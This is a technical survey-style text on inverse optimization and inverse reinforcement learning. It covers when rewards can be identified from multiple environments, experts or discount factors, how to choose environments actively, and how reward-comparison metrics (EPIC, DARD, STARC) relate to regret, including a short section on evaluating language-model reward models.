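Real decisions may not be exactly optimal for any nonzero cost. The review *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) therefore defines the problem to include finding costs or constraints that make decisions approximately optimal. One way to measure the error is how much more a decision costs than the best one.

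The choice of normalization can therefore change the estimated costs. Suppose the shopper buys slightly more than necessary, averaging 3.5 portions of rice and 1.2 of beans over many weeks. If the analyst requires the two costs to add up to 1, the average excess is smallest when beans cost three times as much as rice. If the analyst fixes the cost of rice at 1, the average excess is smallest when both foods cost the same. Beans might really cost twice as much as rice, and more weeks with the same averages would not correct either estimate, because the average excess depends only on the average purchase.

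### What counts as success?

A control designer may need only some reasonable cost function. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) explains that finding the optimal feedback law for a given cost function is practically impossible for nonlinear systems with more than a few states. Designers instead construct feedback laws and show that each minimizes some meaningful cost function. They start with no particular cost function in mind, so it doesn't matter if a law also minimizes others.

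Operations researchers typically want a cost that reproduces the decision and stays close to their prior estimate, the nominal cost. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025), which covers problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, evaluates its method partly by how close the recovered cost is to the nominal one. This standard is sensible when the nominal cost comes from good accounts, but it does not test whether the recovered cost is the decision-maker's true cost.

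Obermayer and Muckler assumed that people who steer a vehicle or track a target try to optimize something, and they wanted to find the true criterion. They used published mathematical models of human operators to calculate what it might be. The results were inconclusive. Some trends were consistent with optimization, but some of the models did not fit the theory. Such a failure is hard to interpret, because the operator may not be optimizing or may be minimizing a cost outside the assumed class.

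Predicting an agent's actions requires less information than identifying its cost. Jin and colleagues prove that all costs in their model that reproduce the observed actions also predict the same actions throughout the affine hull of the observed states. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, and that of three points not on a line is the plane through them. Three such states are therefore enough to predict the cart controller's action in any state, even if infinitely many costs fit. The theorem assumes that the dynamics and the planning horizon stay the same. In numerical tests with noisy observations, Jin and colleagues also predicted actions accurately for different horizons.

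Two costs that lead to the same controller can lead to different ones when the dynamics change. Suppose each unit of speed now moves the cart two units per step, so that $x'=x+2v$. For a controller with no deadline, the cost $x^2+v^2+u^2$ then leads to gains of 0.319 and 1.537, while $x^2+2xv+2v^2+u^2$, which was equivalent under the original dynamics, leads to gains of 0.346 and 1.572.

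## Can more environments, discount factors or experts pin down the reward?

Reusing an inferred reward is risky when the dynamics change, but observing the same agent in a second environment with different dynamics can rule out rewards that its behavior in the first could not.

Each environment leaves its own set of changes to the reward undetected. For a noisy agent with a known $\lambda$, the formula of Cao and colleagues shows that these are the changes

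$$d(s,a)=w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(S')\mid s,a],$$

one for each function $w$ of the states. The transition law and the discount factor both appear in this expression, so another environment usually leaves a different set. If two agents share a reward, a change escapes both of them only if it belongs to both sets. Adding a constant always does, and the question is whether anything else does too. (For optimal agents the same reasoning applies to cones of feasible rewards.)

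### An experimenter who can build any environment

Amin and Singh call an ambiguity representational if no environment could resolve it, like the scale of a state reward, and experimental if another environment could. They prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition law can remove all experimental ambiguity about an optimal agent's state rewards.

Their procedure starts by finding the best state. The experimenter pairs up the states and builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which of the two is better. One environment tests all pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter can find the worst state in the same way.

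The experimenter then makes the best and worst states permanent. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst otherwise. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method, the $p$ at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the agent accepts the gamble at $p=0.5$, the state's reward is at most 0.5, so the next experiment offers $p=0.25$, and so on.

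The number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and a precision of $\epsilon$. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 are enough: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles. But the experimenter has to see the agent's full policy each time and be able to move the agent from any state to any other in one step. Few experimenters can do that with, for example, a mouse in a maze.

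### Two noisy agents

Noisy agents reveal more, and two environments can be enough. Suppose two agents have the same reward and the same known $\lambda$, but different transition laws or discount factors. Let $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ be their policies and $v$ and $\tilde v$ their soft value functions. Writing the formula for the reward once for each agent and subtracting gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}=\big(\tilde v(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(S')\mid s,a]\big)-\big(v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(S')\mid s,a]\big).$$

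The observer knows the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is linear in the unknown values. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ that satisfy

$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(S')\mid s,a]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(S')\mid s,a]\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if only constant functions satisfy this equation. If they are, the data determine $v$, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

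Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this definition into a test that a computer can run. With $k$ actions and transition matrices $P_a$ and $\tilde P_a$, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma P_{a_1}&I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{a_k}&I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

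The columns of the left half of the matrix span the reward changes that don't affect behavior in the first environment, and the columns of the right half span those that don't affect behavior in the second. Each half has rank $|S|$ because $I-\gamma P_a$ is invertible, so the two sets of changes intersect in a space of dimension $2|S|$ minus the rank of the whole matrix. If that rank is $2|S|-1$, the intersection is one-dimensional and contains only changes that add the same constant to every reward.

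### Checking it in the two rooms

Take the original building and a half-rewired one, in which *stay* and *switch* trade effects in room 0 only. In the second building, *stay* always leads to room 1 and *switch* always leads to room 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&1&-0.9\\0&0.1&0&0.1\\1&-0.9&0.1&0\\-0.9&1&-0.9&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the rows stand for staying in room 0, staying in room 1, switching in room 0 and switching in room 1.

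If $w$ and $\tilde w$ describe the same change to the reward, the row for staying in room 1 gives $0.1\,w(1)=0.1\,\tilde w(1)$, and the row for switching in room 1 then gives $w(0)=\tilde w(0)$. The row for staying in room 0 becomes $0.1\,w(0)=w(0)-0.9\,w(1)$, so $w(0)=w(1)$. Therefore $w$ and $\tilde w$ must be the same constant, and the rank is 3, as required.

The table shows how the second source of data distinguishes three reward functions that fit behavior in the original building equally well. Each pair of percentages gives a maximum-causal-entropy agent's chance of moving from room 0 to room 1 and its chance of staying in room 1, with $\lambda=1$. All rewards are given for actions.

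| Reward | Original building, $\gamma=0.9$ | Half-rewired building, $\gamma=0.9$ | Original building, $\gamma=0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room reward | 71%, 71% | 71%, 71% | 62%, 62% |
| 0.9 × move reward | 71%, 71% | 29%, 71% | 71%, 71% |
| Shaped room reward | 71%, 71% | under 1%, under 1% | 99%, 99% |

Most pairs of unrelated environments seem to pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition laws for 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. In a grid of 100 squares, two environments passed when they differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray. The test also extends to more experts, each of whom adds another unknown value function.

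### Two discount factors

The last column of the table suggests that a second building may be unnecessary if the observer can find a less patient agent. When only the discount factor differs, the equation for $w$ and $\tilde w$ becomes

$$w(s)-\tilde w(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,w(S')-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde w(S')\mid s,a\big].$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so in each state the quantity $u=\gamma w-\tilde\gamma\tilde w$ must have the same expected next value for every action. If only constants have this property, then $u$ is a constant, $w-\tilde w$ is the same constant, and $w$ and $\tilde w$ are constant too. Rolland and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary. Two discount factors therefore identify the reward exactly when every non-constant function of the state has an expected next value that depends on the action in at least one state. Under the same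 condition, an observer can identify a reward that depends only on the state by watching a single noisy agent.

The two rooms meet the condition, because the agent chooses which room comes next. Let $L$ be the log-odds of the right action, which are 0.9 for the patient agent and 0.5 for the impatient one. Both agents make mistakes equally often in the two rooms, and in that case $\delta=v(1)-v(0)$ equals $r(1,\textit{switch})-r(0,\textit{stay})$, which is the same for both. The extra reward for switching out of room 0 instead of staying there is $L-\gamma\delta$, also the same for both. Equating the two expressions gives

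$$\delta=\frac{L_1-L_2}{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}=\frac{0.9-0.5}{0.9-0.5}=1.$$

The extra reward for switching is then $0.9-0.9\times 1=0$, and the observer recovers the room reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Rewards fitted to a single agent with a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced its policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. They also show that two discount factors always suffice for a one-dimensional linear system whose reward is known to be quadratic.

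Passing the test does not guarantee a precise estimate. If the second agent's discount factor were 0.89, the formula would divide by 0.01, and an error of 0.01 in one log-odds value would move the estimate of $\delta$ from 1 to 0 or 2. If the estimate were 0, the observer would infer the scaled move reward. Measuring the log-odds that precisely takes nearly 50,000 choices. Cao and colleagues recommend using the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest to check how strongly the equations amplify errors.

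Tiny errors in the transition probabilities can also raise the rank of the matrix and make two useless environments look sufficient. Rolland and colleagues prove that a pass on the rank test is trustworthy if the matrix's second-smallest singular value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix. In the half-rewired example, this singular value is 0.2, so errors of up to 0.11 are tolerable.

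### What no number of experts can reveal

If a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down or sideways at every step, it alternates between black and white squares whatever it does. A bonus for standing on black therefore has no effect on its choices, and observing both patient and impatient players would not reveal the bonus.

The color of the square is an exogenous variable, meaning its next value depends only on its current value and not on the agent's actions. The weather and the stock market are more practical examples. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains such a variable, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant and even if the variable behaves differently for each expert. This is because a bonus that depends only on the variable adds the same expected amount to every policy's return.

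This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't control the variable. Someone who loves sunshine and someone who is indifferent to it may behave identically at home, but they will choose differently when offered a trip to a sunnier place. Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward in a simulated grid with 400 states and a random wind, and observing more than four experts under different winds did not help. But the reward they learned from four experts still produced the optimal policy under a new distribution of winds.

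They also studied a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two versions of the model with different amounts of fluctuation gave a matrix of rank 552, far short of the required 799. The shortfall arises partly because productivity is exogenous, and partly because capital evolves in the same way in both versions, so shaping based on capital alone is also undetectable.

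Assumptions about the reward's form can remove the remaining ambiguity. If the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment, they can determine all three weights from the same two experts. This also fixes the reward's additive constant, because no nonzero combination of these features is the same in every state and for every action.

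### What the observer must know about the experts

These results assume that all experts have the same reward, and that the observer knows each one's discount factor and $\lambda$. Suppose the impatient agent in the two rooms has $\beta=1.8$ instead of 1. Its log-odds are then $1.8\times 0.5=0.9$, the same as the patient agent's. An observer who assumes $\beta=1$ for both calculates $\delta=0$ and infers 0.9 times the move reward. This fits both agents' choices exactly but predicts the wrong choices in the rewired building. The data would be the same if the impatient agent had $\beta=1$ but valued room 1 at 1.8.

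Assuming the wrong discount factor also distorts the estimate. If the observer believes the impatient agent discounts by 0.8 when it discounts by 0.5, the estimate of $\delta$ is 4 instead of 1. As the prescription drug example showed, learning someone's discount factor from choices requires its own restrictions.

Larger problems offer some protection because they have many more equations than unknowns. With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 equations for 35 independent unknowns, so two experts with different rewards would usually produce data that no single reward can explain. The two rooms have only four equations for three unknowns, and the example above happens to satisfy the extra one.

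An observer could follow one person whose circumstances change, rather than look for several people with the same goals. Rolland and colleagues point out that their results apply to this case as long as the reward stays fixed and the person adapts to each change.

### Choosing where to watch

In practice, demonstrations are hard to collect and the experimenter can choose from only a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh consider mazes in which the experimenter can add or remove walls but cannot move the agent at will. An agent that walks straight to a large prize reveals little about a smaller one. If the walls put the large prize 11 steps away and the small one 4 steps away, the agent's choice reveals something about their relative size.

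Their greedy method picks the environment that eliminates the largest volume of remaining rewards when the agent responds in the least informative way. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to do nearly as well. They also tested estimates from single mazes, on grids of 100 squares where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many such estimates was wrong by more than 5 on some square.

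In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis searched for environments where the current reward estimate was likely to perform worst. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this approach learned more transferable rewards than choosing environments at random, but had no theoretical guarantee.

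Villin and colleagues give a guarantee that holds when the expert is noisy with a known temperature and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method has two phases.

1. In the warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the weights is roughly right.
2. In the active phase, it calculates how much each environment would add to what it already knows, and requests the next demonstration where this information gain is greatest.

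An environment is informative about a change to the weights if the change would noticeably alter the expert's policy there. The gain is large when an environment is informative about changes that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. For example, if nine of ten buildings are copies of the original two rooms and one is half-rewired, taking turns collects 90% of the demonstrations in copies, while the active method soon selects the tenth building.

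After $n$ rounds, the worst loss of return across the available environments is of order $1/n$, ignoring logarithms, because the squared error in the identifiable weights shrinks at this rate and the loss near the optimum is proportional to that squared error. The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. In an environment outside the set, an additional loss can remain however much data is collected, because the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal. An incorrect temperature also adds error.

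In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten random 20-state environments, then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. The "mixed" sets contained both similar and isolated environments. The table gives the worst loss of return, multiplied by 100.

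| How the learner chose environments | Evenly different set | Mixed set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Using several environments mattered most in the evenly different sets, where actively choosing among them made little difference. Active choice helped more in the mixed sets and had no advantage when all ten environments revealed the same information.

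The largest saving came from a set of 100 mazes, where active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The theorem does not cover this version, since its guarantee requires a warm-up. With a warm-up, which took up a third of the budget, active choice caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same.

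### When another player is the environment

In a game, an agent's circumstances include what the other players do. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so it can choose a better policy.

Suppose a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a park, and a poacher chooses where to hunt. Hunting in the south is worth 0. In the north, a cautious poacher gains 4 if the ranger is away and loses 2 if the ranger is there, while a reckless one gains 1 either way. If the ranger patrols the north half the time, the north is worth 1 on average to both, so with $\beta=1$ each goes there 73% of the time. The ranger could not tell them apart by watching where they hunt, even for years. But if the ranger always patrolled the north, the cautious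 poacher would go there only 12% of the time, while the reckless one would still go 73% of the time.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that some games have this problem whichever single policy the leader uses. Even with unlimited observations, no method can reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain positive level. Their solution is for the leader to vary its policy, choosing policies that make the follower's responses informative. If the follower has a known temperature and a reward that is linear in known features, the leader's loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ interactions, again ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. The rate is slower than $1/n$ because a small error about the follower can lead the leader to choose a very different policy, so the loss can be proportional to the error itself rather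 than its square.

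## How can the difference between two rewards be measured?

A learned reward is rarely exactly equivalent to the true one, so researchers need a way to measure how far apart they are. The simplest way is to treat each reward as a list of numbers and calculate the Euclidean distance. In the two rooms, the four numbers are the rewards for staying in room 0, switching out of it, staying in room 1 and switching out of it. The room reward is $(0,0,1,1)$ and the shaped reward is $(0,9,0,-9)$. They are $\sqrt{9^2+1^2+10^2}=13.5$ apart, although they lead to the same behavior. The negated room reward, $(0,0,-1,-1)$, is only 2.8 away from the room reward, but an agent that maximizes it avoids room 1.

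Researchers more often train a policy on the learned reward and check how well it does under the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this takes a lot of computation and cannot tell a bad reward from failed training. The method can also miss errors. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third, the agent still goes to A. The error shows only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

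They and later researchers compare the rewards directly, in three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a canonical one, chosen so that equivalent rewards have the same replacement.
2. Divide by a measure of size, so that doubling a reward makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

### Projecting out the shaping

The canonical reward has a simple geometric form. The changes to $r(s,a)$ that amount to potential shaping form a flat subspace through the origin. In the two rooms, $(0.1,1,0,-0.9)$ and $(0,-0.9,0.1,1)$ span it. Every reward is the sum of a part inside this subspace, which has no effect on behavior, and a part perpendicular to it. For the room reward, the perpendicular part is

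$$\tfrac{9}{362}\,(-19,\,1,\,19,\,-1)\approx(-0.47,\ 0.02,\ 0.47,\ -0.02).$$

The shaped reward has the same perpendicular part, and the negated reward has the opposite one. The table gives each reward's distance from the room reward at each stage.

| Reward | Euclidean distance | After projection | After projection and normalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled room reward | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0 |
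| Shaped room reward | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Move reward | 1.41 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Stay reward | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Constant reward | 1.41 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Negated room reward | 2.83 | 1.34 | 2 |

Four rewards with very different effects are the same Euclidean distance from the room reward. After both steps, the distance is zero for the three rewards that rank all policies the same way as the room reward, and largest for the one that reverses the ranking.

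The angle between the projected rewards matters because a policy's expected return is the sum of its occupancy measure times the reward. Shaping is perpendicular to the difference between the occupancy measures of any two policies that start from the same states, so it cannot affect how policies compare. Once the projection removes shaping, each reward gives a direction in which returns increase. If two rewards point in nearly the same direction, a policy that is good for one cannot be very bad for the other.

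Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the distance after projection but before normalization. Scale matters here because the agent also receives a bonus of known size for acting randomly. They prove that if this bonus is steep and some regularity conditions hold, the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward is at least one constant times the squared distance and at most another. The lower constant can be tiny. For the entropy bonus, the value they guarantee for it shrinks exponentially as the effective planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows. Without a steep bonus, the lower bound fails.

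### EPIC: a distance for any environment

Calculating the projection requires the transition law. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that does not depend on it, since a system may later act in a different environment. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and another state. Shaping cancels because raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ by the same amount. For the room reward, the result is 0.45 for any step that ends in room 1 and −0.45 for any step that ends in room 0.

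EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The EPIC distance between two rewards can depend on which transitions are used to compute it. If the move reward depends only on the action, its distance from the room reward is 0 over the four transitions that can occur in the original building, but 0.71 over all eight combinations of room, action and next room. The larger distance reflects the opposite choices that the two rewards lead to in the rewired building.

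Gleave and colleagues bound the regret, which is the return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is expected return under $R_A$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A)-G_A(\pi_B)\ \le\ \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. The bound holds in any environment for which such a $K$ exists, but it is loose. In the two-room example, with uniform coverage of all eight transitions, the bound is at least 900 times the distance. No policy in this example can lose more than 9, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.01.

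In tests, the distance was more useful than this bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a simulated maze in four ways and trained a new policy on each. The rewards learned from numerical labels and from preferences had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and their policies had returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 with the true reward. The two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had returns of −27 and −31. The same two groups appeared when the researchers moved the maze's wall. Because the test had only four rewards, which fell into two groups, it is weak evidence that EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality.

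They also designed a reward to make the method fail. "Mirage" equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on transitions from random behavior and almost zero on transitions from an expert, but a policy trained on it had a return of −30. Mixing random and expert behavior raised the distance to 0.40.

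*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which examines methods that improve a reward over several rounds, reports less favorable results for EPIC. On two sets of robotics tasks, the rank correlations between a reward's benchmark score and its EPIC distance from the reference reward were −0.08 and +0.08, so the distance did not predict success. The transitions came from a competent policy, the same kind of narrow coverage that hid the mirage, so the result may be partly due to the sampling rather than to EPIC itself.

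### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it may need the reward for a transition that can never happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has no training data there and may return almost any number. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw next states from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

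$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows from $s$ and action $A$, and $S''$ follows from $s'$ and action $A$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. The last term can still involve impossible transitions, because $S''$ follows from $s'$ and not from $S'$. In the two rooms, for example, it can require the reward for staying in room 0 and ending up in room 1.

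Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in a simulated robot arm task. A policy trained on a reward learned from labels had a return of 82, while one trained on a reward learned from preferences had a return of 33. EPIC put the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward than the label-based one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD ordered them correctly (0.064 against 0.050). But the small gap between the DARD distances gives little indication of how much worse the preference-based policy is.

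In their other environment, where an agent dodges bouncing balls, they built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and is random noise elsewhere. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD, and a policy trained on it did well. For the learned rewards in this environment, they chose input features that were vulnerable to impossible transitions, so the test favored DARD. They also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robotics tasks with very short time steps, because noise then dominates the comparison.

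### STARC: a distance for one environment

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes successor-state redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics whose canonical form removes it along with shaping. One such form is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

for any fixed policy $\pi$. This is the advantage function of $\pi$, which shaping leaves unchanged, and averaging over next states removes redistribution. If $\pi$ chooses at random in the two rooms, the room values are 4.5 and 5.5, and the canonical room reward is 0.45 for the right action and −0.45 for the wrong one. The projection in the table above is another valid canonical form.

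Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove two bounds on regret, which they measure as a share of the range of returns between the best and worst policies:

- Soundness: if $R_2$ favors $\pi_2$ over $\pi_1$, then changing from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most a constant times the distance under $R_1$.
- Completeness: for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the distance.

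The bounds cover all pairs of policies, which makes them stricter than a comparison of optimal policies. An earlier example was a lopsided reward under which room 0 is worth 50 and room 1 is worth −20, with losses of 1 for staying in room 0 and 100 for leaving room 1. It has the same optimal policy as the room reward, but after projection and normalization the distance between the two is 1.35, almost as large as for an unrelated reward. An agent that starts in room 0, moves to room 1 and then leaves it 5% of the time has a return of 8.6 under the room reward, while one that never leaves room 0 has a return of 0. The lopsided reward ranks the second agent higher because it penalizes leaving room 1 so heavily. An agent partly trained on the lopsided reward could therefore lose almost all the return available under the room reward, although a fully optimized one would lose none.

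To compare the metrics, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of rewards. They calculated how strongly each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric above with Euclidean normalization and distance. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

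They also prove that all sound and complete metrics are equivalent up to constant factors. These factors may be large, so some metrics may still be more useful than others in practice.

### What should a reward distance guarantee?

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the transition law | None | A model | A model or samples |
| Ignores shaping and positive scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
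| Ignores redistribution | No | No | Yes |
| Upper bound on regret | Relative to the size of the reward | None proved | Relative to the range of returns |
| Lower bound on regret | No | Not in every environment | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's upper bound is relative to the wrong quantity, since a reward can contain large numbers that make no difference to any policy. Suppose two agents would both receive 100 for choosing to stay in a room but ending up in the other one, which never happens in the original building. For all other transitions, one agent has the room reward and the other has its negation. The agents have opposite goals, but the EPIC distance between their rewards over all eight transitions is only 0.01, because the shared, irrelevant values dominate the correlation.

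Gleave and colleagues deliberately give no lower bound on regret. They point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same reward, so regret is zero for any two rewards. A distance that ignores the environment therefore cannot guarantee a minimum regret above zero in every environment.

Skalse and colleagues use the transition law of the environment where the reward will be applied, which works only if someone can sample from that environment. The move reward has a STARC distance of 0 from the room reward in the original building and the largest possible distance in the rewired one. A user who does not know where the reward will be applied has reason to prefer EPIC, although its guarantee is weaker.

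In large environments, all three methods rely on sampling. EPIC needs only a batch of transitions, and Gleave and colleagues computed a rough estimate for a simple task in 17 seconds. DARD also needs an accurate transition model. STARC needs an estimate of $V^{\pi}$, which a neural network can learn. When Skalse and colleagues used this approach for a robot arm with continuous movements, they estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it as 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with an additional, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These estimates are in the right order but are too noisy to show that a learned reward is safe to optimize.

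### When low training error permits high regret

Developers usually know only a reward's average error on data like its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret, and the example of the two rooms shows why.

Suppose the training data come from someone who takes the right action 99% of the time in either room. This person is in room 0 on 1% of steps and stays there on 1% of those, so staying in room 0 makes up one step in 10,000. A learned reward that gives that step 2 instead of 0, and is otherwise correct, has an average error of 0.0002. An agent that optimizes it goes to room 0 and stays there, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward.

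The training error has to be small compared with the frequency of the rarest relevant step. If the average error is $\epsilon$ and each state-action pair makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, no single reward can be off by more than $\epsilon/p$, and the regret is at most $2\epsilon/\big(p(1-\gamma)\big)$. In the example, this bound is 40, far above the largest possible regret of 9. The bound falls below 9 only if the average error is below 0.000045.

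A KL penalty for departing from the demonstrator's policy helps because it penalizes rare actions heavily. With $\lambda=1$, always staying in room 0 incurs a penalty of $\log 100=4.6$ per step, which outweighs the erroneous reward of 2. But an erroneous reward of 10 would outweigh the penalty, and the average error would still be only 0.001. If the demonstrator stays in room 0 with probability $q$, the penalty grows only with $\log(1/q)$ as $q$ shrinks, while the largest reward error consistent with a fixed average error grows in proportion to $1/q$. So for any fixed penalty weight and any positive training error, a sufficiently rare action can still cause high regret.

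### Comparing language models' reward models

For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, STARC computes a reward's canonical form by taking each response's score and subtracting the average score of a fixed model's responses to the same prompt. This removes any constant added to all of that prompt's scores. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC-like distances and STARC among the ways to evaluate reward functions, but developers mostly use simpler measures.

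One way to compare two reward models is by how similarly they rank the same responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) does this with answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It uses Kendall's tau, the share of response pairs that two models order the same way minus the share they order differently. Tau ignores differences in scale, which were large among these models, and depends on which responses are included.

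Benchmarks usually measure ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. How well accuracy predicts performance depends on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts performance when a reward model selects the best of several finished responses. When the reward model trains a language model, performance also depends on whether the two come from the same model family. *RewardBench 2* cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that the spread of a reward model's scores on a prompt also affects training.

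Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model is right for good reasons. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of language models trained with these reward models, while a score that also took the rationale into account had a correlation of 0.95. However, the accuracies were all between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

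*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts all ranking mistakes equally, although some don't harm training and others help it. It proposes versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm. Across three families of language models, these versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than standard accuracy did, but their correlation with performance was sometimes still weak.

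## When does a learned reward fail in a new environment?

A learned reward can be at distance zero from the true reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place and still lead to the worst possible behavior in another environment. Whether this happens depends on what changes in the environment and how the learner represents the reward.

### The same shaping, stored in two ways

In the half-rewired building, *stay* and *switch* swap effects in room 0 only. An agent with the room reward presses *stay* in room 0, which moves it to room 1. It remains there and earns a return of 9.

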